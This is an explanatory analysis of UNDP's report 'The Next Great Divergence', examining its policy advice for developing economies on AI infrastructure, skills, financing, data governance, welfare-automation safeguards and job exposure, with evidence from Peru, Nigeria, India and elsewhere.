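# Policy recommendations for developing economies in UNDP's "The Next Great Divergence"

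## What does the report ask of governments, and why does its advice differ by country?

In December 2025 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN agency that works on poverty and development, published *The Next Great Divergence: Why AI May Widen Inequality Between Countries*. The report is about how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect the gap between rich and poor countries, with Asia and the Pacific as the test case. Its main recommendation is that governments invest more in digital infrastructure, education and training, fair competition, and social protection, meaning programmes such as cash transfers, pensions and unemployment benefits. Its goal, quoted in *UN warns about AI becoming another ‘Great Divergence’ between rich and poor* (Kurtenbach, 2025), is "to democratize access to AI so that every country and community can benefit". The principal author is Michael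 Muthukrishna, a professor at the London School of Economics and Political Science, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). Kanni Wignaraja, a UN Assistant Secretary-General who directs the UNDP bureau for the region, spoke for the report at its launch in Bangkok, and Philip Schellekens, the bureau's chief economist, presented the contents.

These recommendations are not UN policy. In the volume that collects the report's nine background papers, all by outside researchers, UNDP (2025) states that the findings and recommendations do not represent the official position of the agency or of any member state on its board. In a slide deck also titled *The Next Great Divergence*, Schellekens (2025) condensed the policy chapter into a few tables, which contain the policy framework's principles, steps, dates and country levels.

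### The warning behind the advice

The report's title refers to the nineteenth-century split between countries that historians call the Great Divergence. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article that the Brookings Institution first published, recounts that in 1800 most countries were poor, life expectancy was below 40 and incomes hardly differed between regions. By 1900 the industrial powers had pulled far ahead. Over much of the last half-century, many lower-income countries gained ground through technology and trade, a period that UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) calls an "era of convergence". Schellekens is less positive, and one of his slides describes the catch-up as "only great for some". The fear is that AI will undo this partial progress.

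UNDP explains the danger through two gaps. The capability gap is the difference between countries in their ability to benefit from AI. Average incomes in Asia and the Pacific differ by a factor of about 200, with Singapore at the top and Afghanistan near the bottom, a wider range than Schellekens finds in any other region. About a quarter of the region's people are offline. According to the web page for UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people in some high-income economies already use AI tools, compared with close to 5% in many low-income countries.

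The vulnerability gap is the difference between countries in their exposure to AI's harms and their ability to absorb them. Rich countries can pay to retrain workers, but Schellekens names Viet Nam and the Philippines as economies where AI could displace workers in vulnerable sectors while the government lacks the budget to support them. Slow adoption at home does not protect a country's workers, because a call centre in Manila can lose its contracts when a client abroad automates. Governments with weak regulators may also come to depend on foreign systems that they cannot audit.

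Wignaraja drew a stronger conclusion at the launch. "Where a country starts in this race matters more than ever," she said, according to UNDP's *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* (2025), adding that poorer countries cannot count on catching up as fast as they did before. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Schellekens includes a chart from the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri that distinguishes how long a technology takes to reach a country from how heavily people use it once it arrives. AI spread quickly, gaining 1.2 billion users within three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. Rates of use still differ widely between countries, which fits Wignaraja's view. But three years of data are too few to tell whether the countries that are behind will catch up more slowly than they did with earlier technologies.

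If starting points matter this much, giving every country the same advice makes little sense. UNDP's *Racing Ahead or Left Behind* (2025), a post published before the report's launch, says there is "no one size or one way".

### Principles, steps and dates

The report sets out seven principles for all countries, which Schellekens arranges in three groups. Putting people first means judging AI by its effects on human development, designing for equity from the start, and giving people a collective voice in governance. Governing innovation responsibly means assessing risks and making rules as strict as those risks warrant, as well as ensuring transparency and accountability. Building future-ready systems covers sustainability and resilience, as well as competition and open ecosystems. CADE's *AI and inequality*, a summary of the report's text, adds some specific mechanisms, such as a right to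 appeal decisions that AI has influenced.

Few governments would object to any of the seven principles, which limits how useful they are for making decisions. For example, a new data centre on a coal-heavy grid may free local firms from relying on a foreign cloud provider, which serves competition, but it will also raise emissions, which conflicts with sustainability. Because the principles are not ranked, they can't settle whether to build it.

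The five steps are more practical. A government first sets the frame by deciding what infrastructure, talent, rules, incentives and partnerships it wants for AI. It then diagnoses its readiness by taking a baseline, finding the binding constraints and setting targets. A binding constraint is a shortage that makes other spending nearly useless until someone fixes it. For example, tablets do little for a clinic that loses power every afternoon.

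The third step strengthens foundations, which Schellekens divides into hard and soft levers. Hard levers are physical: internet, power and cooling, devices, secure cloud and data storage, and compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) needed to train and run AI models. Soft levers are skills, institutions, governance and safeguards. In the fourth step, the government moves from pilots to working systems. It connects schools and clinics, widens coverage, keeps prices affordable, supports startups and research, and opens "sandboxes" in which firms can test products under a regulator's supervision.

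Finally, a government writes inclusion into its programmes and tracks who benefits, using dated targets with budgets. Schellekens wants governments to monitor failures and appeals as well as access and usage, and to break the figures down by group, so a ministry could not claim success simply by counting registered users.

Schellekens spreads the work over five years:

| Horizon | Aim | Main actions |
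|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 months | Quick wins and foundations | Extend electricity, internet and devices; set up an AI inclusion task force; pilot a dashboard of exclusion; begin training in AI literacy and ethics; revise procurement guidelines and the laws on data sovereignty and access |
| 1 to 2 years | More capacity, inclusion as routine | Invest in compute, local data centres and energy; balance data access against privacy; create data governance bodies; put inclusion targets and measures into national plans and digital programmes; work with neighbours on hard levers |
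| 3 to 5 years | Mature policy | Refine and enforce regulation; turn successful pilots into standard services; improve the inclusion measures; secure lasting finance; revise the strategy as AI changes |

The timing of two entries is odd. Electricity is scheduled for the first year, though few power programmes move that fast; perhaps Schellekens means only that work should start then. Lasting finance comes in years three to five, after the government has already begun work on power lines, devices, compute and data centres. Most finance ministries would want it earlier.

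### What changes with a country's capacity

The report sets the same timetable for every country but adjusts its advice to three levels of capacity. Lower-capacity countries should concentrate on basic access and affordability, transitional ones on inclusive adoption at scale, and higher-capacity ones on safe innovation, competition and regional public goods, which are resources, such as a language dataset, that several countries fund and all of them can use.

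Papua New Guinea is an example of the lower level. UN News' *Millions of jobs at risk in Asia-Pacific as AI adoption surges* (2025) lists it among the countries where developing AI matters less than giving health workers and farmers simple voice tools that work offline. "The priority isn't necessarily building the most advanced AI," Schellekens says in PMN News' *Pacific workers at risk as AI boom widens inequality, UN warns*. A government that followed his lower-capacity list would start with connectivity, power, devices, cheap digital payments and digital ID. Any AI in frontline services would have to work through network failures and keep a person in charge of decisions. The government would also provide mass literacy training and a minimum of safeguards, chiefly honest procurement and a simple way to complain.

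The list for lower-capacity countries does not include compute, but the timetable calls for every country to invest in compute and local data centres in the second year. Schellekens does not explain how to read the two tables together. Presumably the capacity list should take precedence, since a national data centre would be an odd priority for a government that is still wiring its clinics.

Hanung (2025) reported in the Jakarta Post article *Without strong policies, AI may widen inequalities in Asia-Pacific, UNDP warns* that Indonesia belongs to the transitional group, where most people have internet access but coverage and quality vary, and regulation, funding and skills lag behind. The advice to such countries is to write a national strategy with strong AI policies and more investment in workers' skills. Schellekens also recommends setting common standards for data governance and procurement,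 developing more domestic talent, and avoiding vendor lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier whose system has become too expensive to replace.

One of the background papers reports that Indonesia's national health insurance scheme has gathered 442 billion data points since 2014, and that the agency in charge is developing AI tools to detect fraud and to forecast patients' behaviour and disease. Indonesia therefore has to decide who may use those records and what happens to a patient whom the fraud detector flags by mistake, whereas Papua New Guinea's first problem is whether nurses can get access to any tool at all.

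The borders between capacity levels are less clear than these two cases suggest. Schellekens's table of the levels gives no numerical thresholds and doesn't list the countries at each level. UN News mentions Viet Nam alongside Papua New Guinea, whereas UNDP's *AI could widen global inequalities* (2025), a release from its Viet Nam office, describes almost universal 4G coverage and a national aim to rank among the top 50 countries in AI research and development by 2030. Both descriptions can be true, since a farmer in the Vietnamese highlands may well need a voice tool that works offline, but the Vietnamese government does not necessarily need the same plan as Papua New Guinea's.

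A final set of tables divides the advice into eight sectors, from agriculture and fisheries to security and justice. Each sector has an opportunity, safeguards and a list of things to track. In health, the opportunity is telemedicine and better diagnosis, triage and treatment. The safeguards are privacy, interoperability (so that clinics can exchange records), human judgement, and recourse for patients. Governments should track accuracy, access, waiting times, equity gaps and trust. An X-ray reader that shortened queues in the capital but never reached the district hospitals would do well on accuracy and waiting times but badly on access and equity. The health row has no target values, so each government must set its own from the baseline it measured in the second step.

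### Where the levels came from

Chapter 2 of the background volume, a paper on AI and human security by Zhou Shen (University of Science and Technology of China) and Zhu Xufeng (Tsinghua University), contains earlier versions of the levels, the phases and the two levers. Zhou and Zhu compare countries on four capacities. Technological capacity is infrastructure, data and expertise. Absorptive capacity is the ability to turn gains in one sector into wider benefits. Protective capacity is safety nets and retraining. Development capacity is a country's influence over its own long-term path in an economy that uses AI.

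Zhou and Zhu derive four categories from these, whereas Schellekens has three levels. South Korea and Singapore, in category 1, are strong throughout. India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, in category 2, use AI effectively but do less to protect people from its effects. Viet Nam, the Philippines and Lao PDR, in category 3, plan well but struggle to carry out their plans. Category 4 countries, none of which are named, struggle on every count. A matrix matches each category with its own measures. For instance, category 4 countries should have fundamental safeguards in place before they use AI in critical services, while category 2 countries need transition programmes for workers whose jobs are at risk.

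The phases in this paper have no dates. The 12-month, two-year and five-year marks appear in Schellekens's version. For Zhou and Zhu, the soft lever is mainly AI literacy, but Schellekens widened it to include institutions and governance.

Reducing four categories to three levels loses a distinction between countries with different needs. Categories 2 and 3 are alternatives rather than successive stages, because Zhou and Zhu expect a country leaving category 4 to enter either of them. They think Indonesia's urgent task is to protect people while it keeps deploying AI, and the Philippines' is to build infrastructure and the ability to implement while maintaining the protections it has. If the transitional level covers both countries, both receive the same list of recommendations, which doesn't mention safety nets. A minister who used only the capacity table would therefore miss a call that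 Hanung notes elsewhere in the report, for countries like Indonesia to protect their people from unemployment.

The categories are rough. Zhou and Zhu built them from case examples, using material from governments, media, consultancies and academic work, and they publish no scores. They concede that the groupings are "at a high level of generalization" and that regions within a country can differ just as much. A country's category is therefore a poor guide to what one of its provinces needs. Zhou and Zhu give the example of China, where Beijing and Shanghai fit category 1, Sichuan and Hubei category 2, and the north-east and west category 3 or 4.

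### One country's version

Christophe Bahuet, UNDP's resident representative in the Philippines, applies the framework to that country in *Turning AI into a Force for Competitiveness in the Philippines* (Bahuet, 2026). He reduces the advice to four priorities: affordable and reliable connectivity, data as a public good, stronger governance, and skills for the whole population.

Bahuet puts connectivity first. In the Philippines, 67.25% of individuals use the internet, a lower share than in Thailand or Viet Nam and far below Singapore and Malaysia. Broadband costs 11% of gross national income per person, nearly double the average for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Bahuet is applying the second step of the framework here by identifying a constraint, measuring it and comparing it with other countries. Much of the data that could improve public services is fragmented, and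 some communities and languages hardly appear in it. On governance, Bahuet recommends that the country align its national AI framework with policy in other sectors, such as energy, and use its 2026 chairmanship of ASEAN to promote shared computing.

The four priorities in Bahuet's article span more than one capacity level. Affordable access is the main item for lower-capacity countries, while joining up scattered data and strengthening institutions are on the list for transitional ones. This is probably a strength of the article, which starts from the country's actual shortages and never assigns it a level. But Bahuet sets no target for internet use or broadband prices and doesn't estimate the cost of any of the priorities.

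### Costs, funders and choices

Schellekens mentions "sustainable financing" several times and wants targets to come "with budgets", but his framework's tables list no costs or funders. A government cannot tell from them whether the first-year list would cost a small part of its budget or several times what it has.

There is also no rule for choosing what to fund when money is short. The closest thing to one is the search for binding constraints, which directs spending to whatever holds back everything else. But Schellekens doesn't say how to recognise such a constraint, and Zhou and Zhu give a reason to doubt that a single one exists. They argue that even basic AI applications are only theoretical without infrastructure, and that without widespread digital literacy, new infrastructure is more likely to deepen inequality than to reduce it. If they are right, a poor country has to pay for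 both at once. UNDP's own statements differ in emphasis, since the 2026 article makes human capital the priority while the first-year list begins with electricity.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) comes somewhat closer to setting an order of spending, at least by indicating that the expensive items can wait. Under its "adopt, adapt, and advance" framework, countries can begin with low-cost tools that run over text messages, voice calls and basic phones, fit AI to local languages and institutions, and build up skills and infrastructure gradually.

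Zhou and Zhu are franker than Schellekens about where the money should come from. They write that reliable electricity, fast connections and computing resources will require new funding models, which "thus far have proved elusive".

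## What should be built first, and can poorer countries pay for it?

Most of what UNDP wants the poorest countries to build first, such as power lines and digital ID, has little to do with AI. The World Bank has similar priorities. In its *World Development Report 2026*, it accepts that computing power and shared data help countries adapt AI to local needs, but says reliable electricity, internet access and good schools arguably matter more.

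### Power, connections and phones

The World Bank's figures give an idea of how far the poorest countries have to go:

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with electricity, 2023 | Under half | Nearly all |
| People using the internet, 2024 | About a quarter | 93% |
| Adults who own a mobile phone, 2024 | 63% | 95% |
| Price of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | About 60% | About 4% |
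| Price of a basic fixed broadband plan, as a share of monthly income | 29% | About 1% |

Having a power line doesn't guarantee power, either. About three-quarters of firms in Sub-Saharan Africa and half of those in South Asia report outages.

A household buys a phone once but pays for its connection every month. At the prices in the table, a year of fixed broadband would take about three and a half months' income, while the phone would take a little over half a month's. Most families would buy smaller amounts of mobile data instead, so few would pay that much. Still, a government that subsidises devices but ignores data prices may be addressing the smaller cost.

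Some of the remedies need little public money. India gradually opened its telecoms sector to full foreign ownership, and the World Bank credits the competition that followed with a rapid rise in internet use. Bangladesh, Brazil, Nigeria and Rwanda have allowed satellite providers such as Starlink, which can reach places that have no cables or masts. Kenya removed its 16% value added tax on handsets, and purchases then rose by more than 200%. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, and the treasury gave up the tax revenue.

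Digital ID and payments are on Schellekens's list because people increasingly need them to take part in the economy. He warned in The Star's *AI's impact could worsen gaps between the world's rich and poor* (2025) that many millions could fall further behind without them and without devices and skills. ID and payment systems also determine what an AI service can do. An AI phone line can explain a fertiliser subsidy to any farmer who calls, but it can't check her entitlement or pay her unless it connects to a register and a payment system.

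### Tools for places with poor connections

A government can try the offline and basic-phone tools that UNDP recommends before it finishes the grid. One such tool helps health workers decide which patients are most urgent. An offline tool runs on the device, so a nurse can use it without a signal, but somebody has to buy a capable tablet and keep it charged. A voice or text service runs on a distant computer and needs only a cheap phone, but it stops working when the network is down. The 37% of adults in low-income countries who have no mobile phone also cannot use it unless they can borrow one.

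Some of the best evidence is for giving farmers weather forecasts, a much simpler service than a chatbot. A study that the World Bank cites found that monsoon forecasts for farmers in the Indian state of Telangana brought more than half the benefit of large irrigation schemes. Training an AI forecasting model takes a lot of computing power, but running one may need only a laptop.

Chatbots are a riskier purchase. The World Bank warns that assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, are particularly expensive to run at scale, and that suppliers currently charge below cost to win customers. A ministry that budgets on today's price could face a much larger bill later. Evidence from health care is also limited. Of nearly 10,000 studies of AI health tools, only 57 tested a tool for frontline staff with real patients in a low-resource setting, and only 17 of those measured its effect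 on patients' health or on the amount, quality or cost of care.

### Which skills?

Schellekens writes that only about one in four urban residents of Asia and the Pacific, and fewer than one in five rural residents, can use basic spreadsheet functions. To raise such skills, UNDP's 2026 article recommends computer science and data science education, data governance training for civil servants, and AI literacy across society.

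Which of these is most urgent depends on the country. In its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, the World Bank advises the countries least ready for AI to work on digital literacy and basic skills, and those further ahead to work on advanced digital skills. People need to learn to read first, but in Sub-Saharan Africa more than 89% of 10-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. The World Bank expects limited returns from teaching AI skills to adults who never mastered the basics.

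The spreadsheet figure is also more relevant to some jobs than to others. A farmer who calls a voice line doesn't need a spreadsheet, though she does need to know her land well enough to recognise bad advice. But a civil servant who can't work with a table of results will struggle to check a supplier's claims about accuracy.

### The laptops in Peru

UNDP bases its argument that skills must come with equipment on One Laptop per Child, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and aimed to give cheap laptops to children in poor countries. According to UNDP's 2026 article, the laptops often went unused or were misused because schools lacked trained teachers, good local content and reliable connections. In remarks at the report's launch, which UNDP published, Muthukrishna likewise said that children with a laptop and internet access "wouldn't do much unless the teachers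 were also trained", and that the lessons had to be localised and part of the curriculum.

Peru ran the largest version of the programme, with 902,000 laptops at about $200 each. That is more than two-fifths of what the country spent per primary pupil in 2009. The first randomised evaluation found no effect on achievement or enrolment after 15 months, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*.

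Because 15 months may have been too short, *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) used ten years of records from 531 other rural primary schools, which the government had randomly assigned to receive laptops or not. It found no significant effect on schools' academic performance and some evidence that fewer pupils moved up a grade on time. Pupils who had laptops were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enrol at university.

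The null result is fairly precise. An earlier version of the paper, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), rules out average gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.05 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 52nd percentile. Some comparison schools later received laptops, which could hide part of a benefit, but they never came close to one per pupil.

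Peru planned to give teachers a 40-hour course over one week, so its failure differs somewhat from the one UNDP describes. When the researchers surveyed 140 of the schools in 2013, 28% of teachers in the comparison schools reported some training with the laptops, and the share was 35 percentage points higher in schools that had received them. Yet teachers in the laptop schools had no better digital skills than those in the comparison schools and used computers in class only a little more. Their pupils became better at operating the laptops but not at using the internet, which the laptops did not have.

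Internet access may have done more. Cueto and colleagues cite work by Lakdawala and colleagues, who tracked Peruvian schools as they got online. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five. This evidence is weaker than the laptop trial because the connections weren't assigned at random, but it suggests that schools need years to learn to use what they receive.

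### An AI tutor in Nigeria

A more recent trial had a much better result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank after-school programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks in 2024, pupils aged about 15 practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. They could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, each with about 30 pupils working in pairs at computers.

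Teachers started each session with a prompt telling the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of simply supplying answers. They then walked around the room to keep pupils on task, but gave no direct instruction. Each teacher had three days of training and a set of session guides that followed the national curriculum.

The researchers assigned places by lottery among 1,328 pupils who had volunteered. Those who won a place scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's material. De Simone and colleagues equate the English gain with 1.5 years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria, a figure that is large partly because pupils there learn little in an ordinary year.

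The results call for caution because only 422 of the 657 pupils with a place, and 337 of the 671 without one, took the final test. The gain remains after statistical corrections for the missing pupils, but the effect on the total score, which also covers digital and AI skills, falls from 0.31 to 0.16 when the largest school is excluded. Pupils with better marks and from better-off homes gained most, so a programme like this could widen the gaps within a school even if everyone improves.

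The pilot cost about $48 per pupil, and the researchers estimate $124 for a full year. Fixed costs, mostly for writing the content, make up 39% of the yearly figure, so a ministry could bring it down towards $75 by spreading them over many more pupils. But the pilot used only schools that already had computer labs. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). In those schools, the tutor would be a small part of the total cost once electricity, internet and computers were included.

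The contrast with Peru fits UNDP's argument but doesn't prove it. The Peruvian study followed village primary schools with offline laptops for a decade, whereas the Nigerian one followed teenage volunteers in a city for six weeks. The Nigerian pupils also got up to 18 extra hours of English. No group in the trial spent those hours with only a teacher or only a chatbot, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. De Simone and colleagues attribute the gain to the programme as a whole. They doubt that extra time with teachers explains it, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little.

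The amount of teacher training probably does not explain the difference, since Nigeria's course was shorter than Peru's. The Nigerian teachers, however, had a guide and a prompt for each session, tied to what their pupils were studying in class. So a ministry with a small budget might do better to pay for good lesson materials than for more days of training. The design of the chatbot's instructions probably matters too. In a trial in Türkiye that the World Bank cites, students who had used an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost access to it than students who had never had one. A version with safeguards for learning largely avoided the problem.

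### Twelve months, and who pays

Extending electricity takes far longer than the 12 months in Schellekens's timetable. Mission 300, a multi-year campaign by the World Bank and its partners, aims to bring energy access to 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2030.

The first-year list is more realistic if read as a list of decisions. Within a year, a government can license satellite providers, cut the tax on handsets, let telecoms companies share fibre networks, and choose which clinics and schools to connect first. It can also put solar panels on some of them, as Peru did for schools in its laptop programme that had no electricity.

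Construction is harder to pay for. The World Bank notes that high debt and limited tax bases leave many developing countries with little room in their budgets, and that the pandemic strained public finances further. It was writing about social programmes, but power lines are paid for from the same budgets. If a government borrows to build a line, it owes interest even if the line has too few paying customers. The Bank also thinks traditional development assistance may not be enough to stop inequality between countries from growing, and that any new global fund would face serious political obstacles.

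Private companies can cover part of the cost, mainly in telecoms, by building networks where enough customers can pay. The government then has to cover remote villages and many schools. This is a good reason to make the rule changes first, because the state won't have to connect the towns that companies reach. But few investors will pay to teach children to read, which has to be funded every year. A low-income country can probably afford the rule changes, a few cheap tools, and power and internet for selected clinics and schools. It almost certainly can't fund universal access within five years from its own revenue.

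### Should clinics and power come before AI?

The World Bank acknowledges that governments with urgent needs in health care and infrastructure may doubt whether they should spend money on AI while its benefits are still uncertain. A health minister whose clinics have no electricity, for example, might reasonably ask why AI belongs in the budget.

The World Bank's own figures on jobs give the objection some support. Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, so on average poorer countries have less to fear from AI in the near term than UNDP's warnings might suggest. But low exposure is partly a result of poverty, since fewer people in poorer countries do the kind of desk work that AI can take over. The Bank also estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing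 economies, close to the 18.7% in rich ones, though workers without electricity or a phone will see little of that gain.

The Bank responds that most of the foundations are worth building anyway. It calls investment in connectivity, compute, local data and applications, and digital skills "largely no-regret", because countries need them for the wider digital economy even if AI disappoints. This is convincing for electricity and literacy, though it also means that AI is hardly the reason to invest in them. But even a worthwhile investment may not be the one to make next, because money spent on a fibre network this year can't be spent on vaccines.

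The reply is weakest for compute. A data centre with too few users would be an expensive mistake. The World Bank itself advises the least-ready countries to rely mostly on cloud services and foreign data centres, and warns that investing too early could divert resources from other critical areas.

The case for funding AI early is stronger where it can stand in for specialists that a country cannot train quickly. The World Bank points out that training enough specialists can take generations, and a district with no agronomist or radiologist will not get one just because its power supply improves. Even so, there should be evidence that a tool works before a poor country pays to use it widely. That evidence is stronger for weather forecasts for farmers than for most health chatbots.

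## Can governments protect people from AI's harms at work and in public services?

AI can harm people who have never used it. A welfare office may stop a family's payments because its software can't match their names to a record, and a company abroad may automate the tasks it used to send to a freelancer in Jakarta. UNDP wants governments to deal with such harms by setting rules for data and AI and by providing social protection. A poor country can probably manage a basic version of the rules, but paying for social protection is much harder.

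### People missing from the records

An AI system needs enough data about a person, or about similar people, to make a good prediction. Women, informal workers and displaced people often leave few records. In chapter 1 of UNDP's background volume, Catherine Tucker and Nan Clement of the MIT Sloan School of Management call these gaps "data deserts" and the resulting harm "algorithmic exclusion".

A national ID number lets a computer tell which records belong to the same person. A lender can use the number to combine a farmer's online purchases with satellite data on her crops, and may then offer her a loan even though she has no credit history. Without a number, the lender can't be sure which records are hers and will probably turn her down.

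People on the register can still be excluded from services. India's Aadhaar system gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to biometric data such as fingerprints, and by 2024 it had enrolled more than 1.3 billion people. Tucker and Clement report that the system could not verify some marginalised people's biometrics, and that poor connections and low literacy still keep some rural communities from getting their full benefits. In chapter 9, Zheng Liang and colleagues at Tsinghua University describe an "automation of exclusion" in Aadhaar's early years, when failed identity checks delayed or blocked payments, especially in remote places.

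Collecting more data on everyone would help with some of these failures but create another danger. A number that links a person to her food ration can also link her to her medical records, purchases and voter registration. Tucker and Clement accept that some communities may prefer to stay less visible, and argue that access to services should not depend on how much data the state holds. A ration shop would probably need a second way to identify people, such as a paper card, for days when the scanner fails.

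### How the safeguards work

The Indian state of Telangana is a good test of the safeguards that UNDP and its background authors propose. It used an automated system called Samagra Vedika to help decide who was eligible for welfare. Urvashi Aneja, Aarushi Gupta and Sasha John of the Digital Futures Lab write in chapter 8 of the background volume that, during the pandemic, the system reportedly excluded some households by mistake and left them no way to challenge the decision. Neither the state government nor the company that owns the rights published the source code or any verifiable evidence that the system worked.

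Before anyone builds such a system, a data governance body would decide which records agencies may link and for what purpose. Liang and colleagues want governments to classify data by sensitivity, collect only what they need, delete any data they don't need, and get people's permission before sharing it with third parties. Such a body is useful only if it can refuse a ministry's request. In 2021 the South Korean government gave a private company about 170 million facial images of citizens and foreigners for an immigration screening system, and civil rights groups challenged the transfer in court.

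Rules that scale with risk keep paperwork light for harmless tools. A chatbot that gives out clinic opening hours needs few checks, while software that can cut off a family's food requires testing, human oversight and a way to appeal. South Korea's AI law follows this approach, requiring human oversight for "high-impact" systems but mainly transparency and output labels for generative AI.

Procurement guidelines may be the most practical measure for a weak state, because a ministry can use them without a new law or regulator. Governments are among the largest buyers of digital technology in many of the region's countries. Before paying, a ministry can demand the error rates, the origin of the training data and an explanation of how the software reaches its results. Telangana could have made publishing this evidence a condition of the contract. But someone in the ministry has to understand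 the answers, and Aneja and colleagues warn that suppliers tend to oversell their products and hide behind jargon. They recommend more technical training for procurement officials than for other staff.

Human review means an official checks the software's recommendation before it takes effect. People tend to defer to computers, so this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Aneja and colleagues point out that a busy official who overrules the system risks blame if the decision turns out badly, whereas one who follows it has an excuse. Reviewers therefore need time to look at a case and permission to overrule the software.

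A right to appeal lets people challenge mistakes that reviewers miss. It only works if the agency tells people that it has made a decision about them, gives a reason, and names a person or office that can reverse it. Liang and colleagues also want clear lines of responsibility, so that the ministry and the supplier can't keep referring a complaint to each other. Appeals also need to be quick, because a family that has lost its ration can't wait six months for a ruling. The safest rule is to continue benefits until someone has heard the appeal.

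Schellekens proposes a dashboard of exclusion that would compare, for each group, the people who should receive a service with those who do. A dashboard built from the welfare register can't show who is missing from the register, so a government needs a separate count, such as a census or household survey. South Korea uses surveys to find out which older, disabled and low-income people need digital support, but many poorer countries have much less data. In Nepal, for example, officials collect public health data infrequently and don't break it down to the local level.

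### Can a small administration enforce this?

Some of the strongest doubts come from three people who work on innovation in UNDP's Asia-Pacific office. In *Why AI in the Public Sector Must Be Shaped, Not Just Deployed*, Lokanathan, Siddiqui and Oprunenco (2025) write that institutions have to regulate "what they barely have the bandwidth to understand". They note that the European Union's AI Act, a model for several governments in the region, assumes abilities that many states lack. A country that copies it may pass a good law without having anyone to enforce it.

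Thailand tries to get around the shortage by dividing the work among four levels. Saksil Segkhonthod, a Thai government expert, described the model at the report's launch, in remarks that UNDP published. National bodies keep the approach consistent and risk-based, while regulators in each sector write the guidance for their own field. Organisations are responsible for how they use AI, and individuals need enough AI literacy to use it sensibly. The advantage is that a banking regulator, for example, already knows how lenders judge borrowers and only has to learn what AI changes.

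This is a sensible design for a country with competent sector regulators. But Thailand ranks 52nd of 170 countries for AI preparedness, according to UNDP's Thailand office, so it is not typical of the countries that most need help. It is also unclear how much legal force the model has. Tucker and Clement describe a Thai decree with stricter duties for riskier AI services as a draft, but their table lists it as implemented in 2023.

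Viet Nam's National Assembly passed a dedicated AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law classifies AI systems as high, medium or low risk and sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Systems that were already running have at least a year to comply, so it is too early to judge how well the government can enforce the law.

Schellekens recommends a minimum set of safeguards and simple redress for lower-capacity countries. That is reasonable, but he doesn't define the minimum. It should at least include a rule that an official must check each case before a programme removes a household, and a desk or phone line where people can complain.

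A rough calculation suggests that even a small ministry could afford to have officials check every removal that software recommends. If the software screened a million households and recommended removing 5% of them, there would be 50,000 cases to check. An official who checked 20 files a day for 220 days a year could handle 4,400, so the ministry would need about 12 officials. If each check required a home visit and an official could make only four a day, it would need about 57. These numbers are invented, but they show that the cost depends mostly on how many people the software flags. A ministry that can't afford to check the cases should not let the software remove anyone.

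Waiting for perfect rules also has drawbacks. Lokanathan and colleagues think officials who have never used a system will struggle to regulate it, so governments should write safeguards into small, low-risk trials and learn from them. A capable state can still make bad decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly collected A$746 million from 381,000 people by automatically demanding that they repay welfare benefits. Australia had far more money and expertise than Telangana, but it let a faulty calculation run without enough human checks.

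### How many jobs are at risk?

The evidence on jobs is less alarming than some of UNDP's headlines. In a sample that UNDP's 2026 article cites, 4.7% of women's jobs had high exposure to automation by AI, compared with 2.4% of men's. Both shares are small, and the gap is largely due to women holding more clerical jobs. Exposure measures which tasks AI could do, and employers may not replace the people who do them. Nearly 80 million workers in Southeast Asia are in occupations exposed to generative AI, but the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) has found little evidence of widespread job losses so far, according to Changemakr Asia's *Nearly 80 Million ASEAN Workers Face Generative AI Exposure*.

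UNDP's article also reports that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5%. The data are from the United States, but neither the article nor the Thai office's press release mentions this. Schellekens names the country on his slide and advises caution, though he adds that the patterns "hold more widely". Young workers in Manila or Dhaka may face the same problem, but the American figures can't establish that.

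UNDP also gives conflicting figures on employers' expectations. In the text of its web page for the report, 75% of surveyed firms expect job losses, but in an infographic on the same page and in the Thai press release, only one in four do. Neither page names the survey. The most likely explanation is that UNDP mixed up two figures from the World Economic Forum's 2023 survey of employers, in which nearly 75% of firms expected to adopt AI and 25% expected it to reduce jobs. One in four is therefore probably the right figure. If that survey is the source, the figure covers firms worldwide, not only those in Asia and the Pacific.

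At the launch, Wignaraja said UNDP's central question is how AI affects the most vulnerable person, who in most of the region's countries is a young woman: "If you protect her, you protect the entire population." As a test for policy, this works fairly well for public services. Liang and colleagues report that in India, AI systems in public administration link services to the registered head of the household, who is often a man, and that many women have no bank account or official ID of their own.

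The test works less well for jobs. A woman whose clerical job AI might automate probably earns a salary, which makes her better off than a farm labourer with no phone, and protecting her income does not help the labourer. Some people can fall outside the test altogether, such as older South Koreans whose pensions arrived late because they had trouble registering online.

### What the report recommends for workers

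Schellekens's policy tables add little to the main report's general call for more social protection. They list no specific benefit or programme that a labour minister could copy. The closest entry is "targeted support" for lower-capacity countries.

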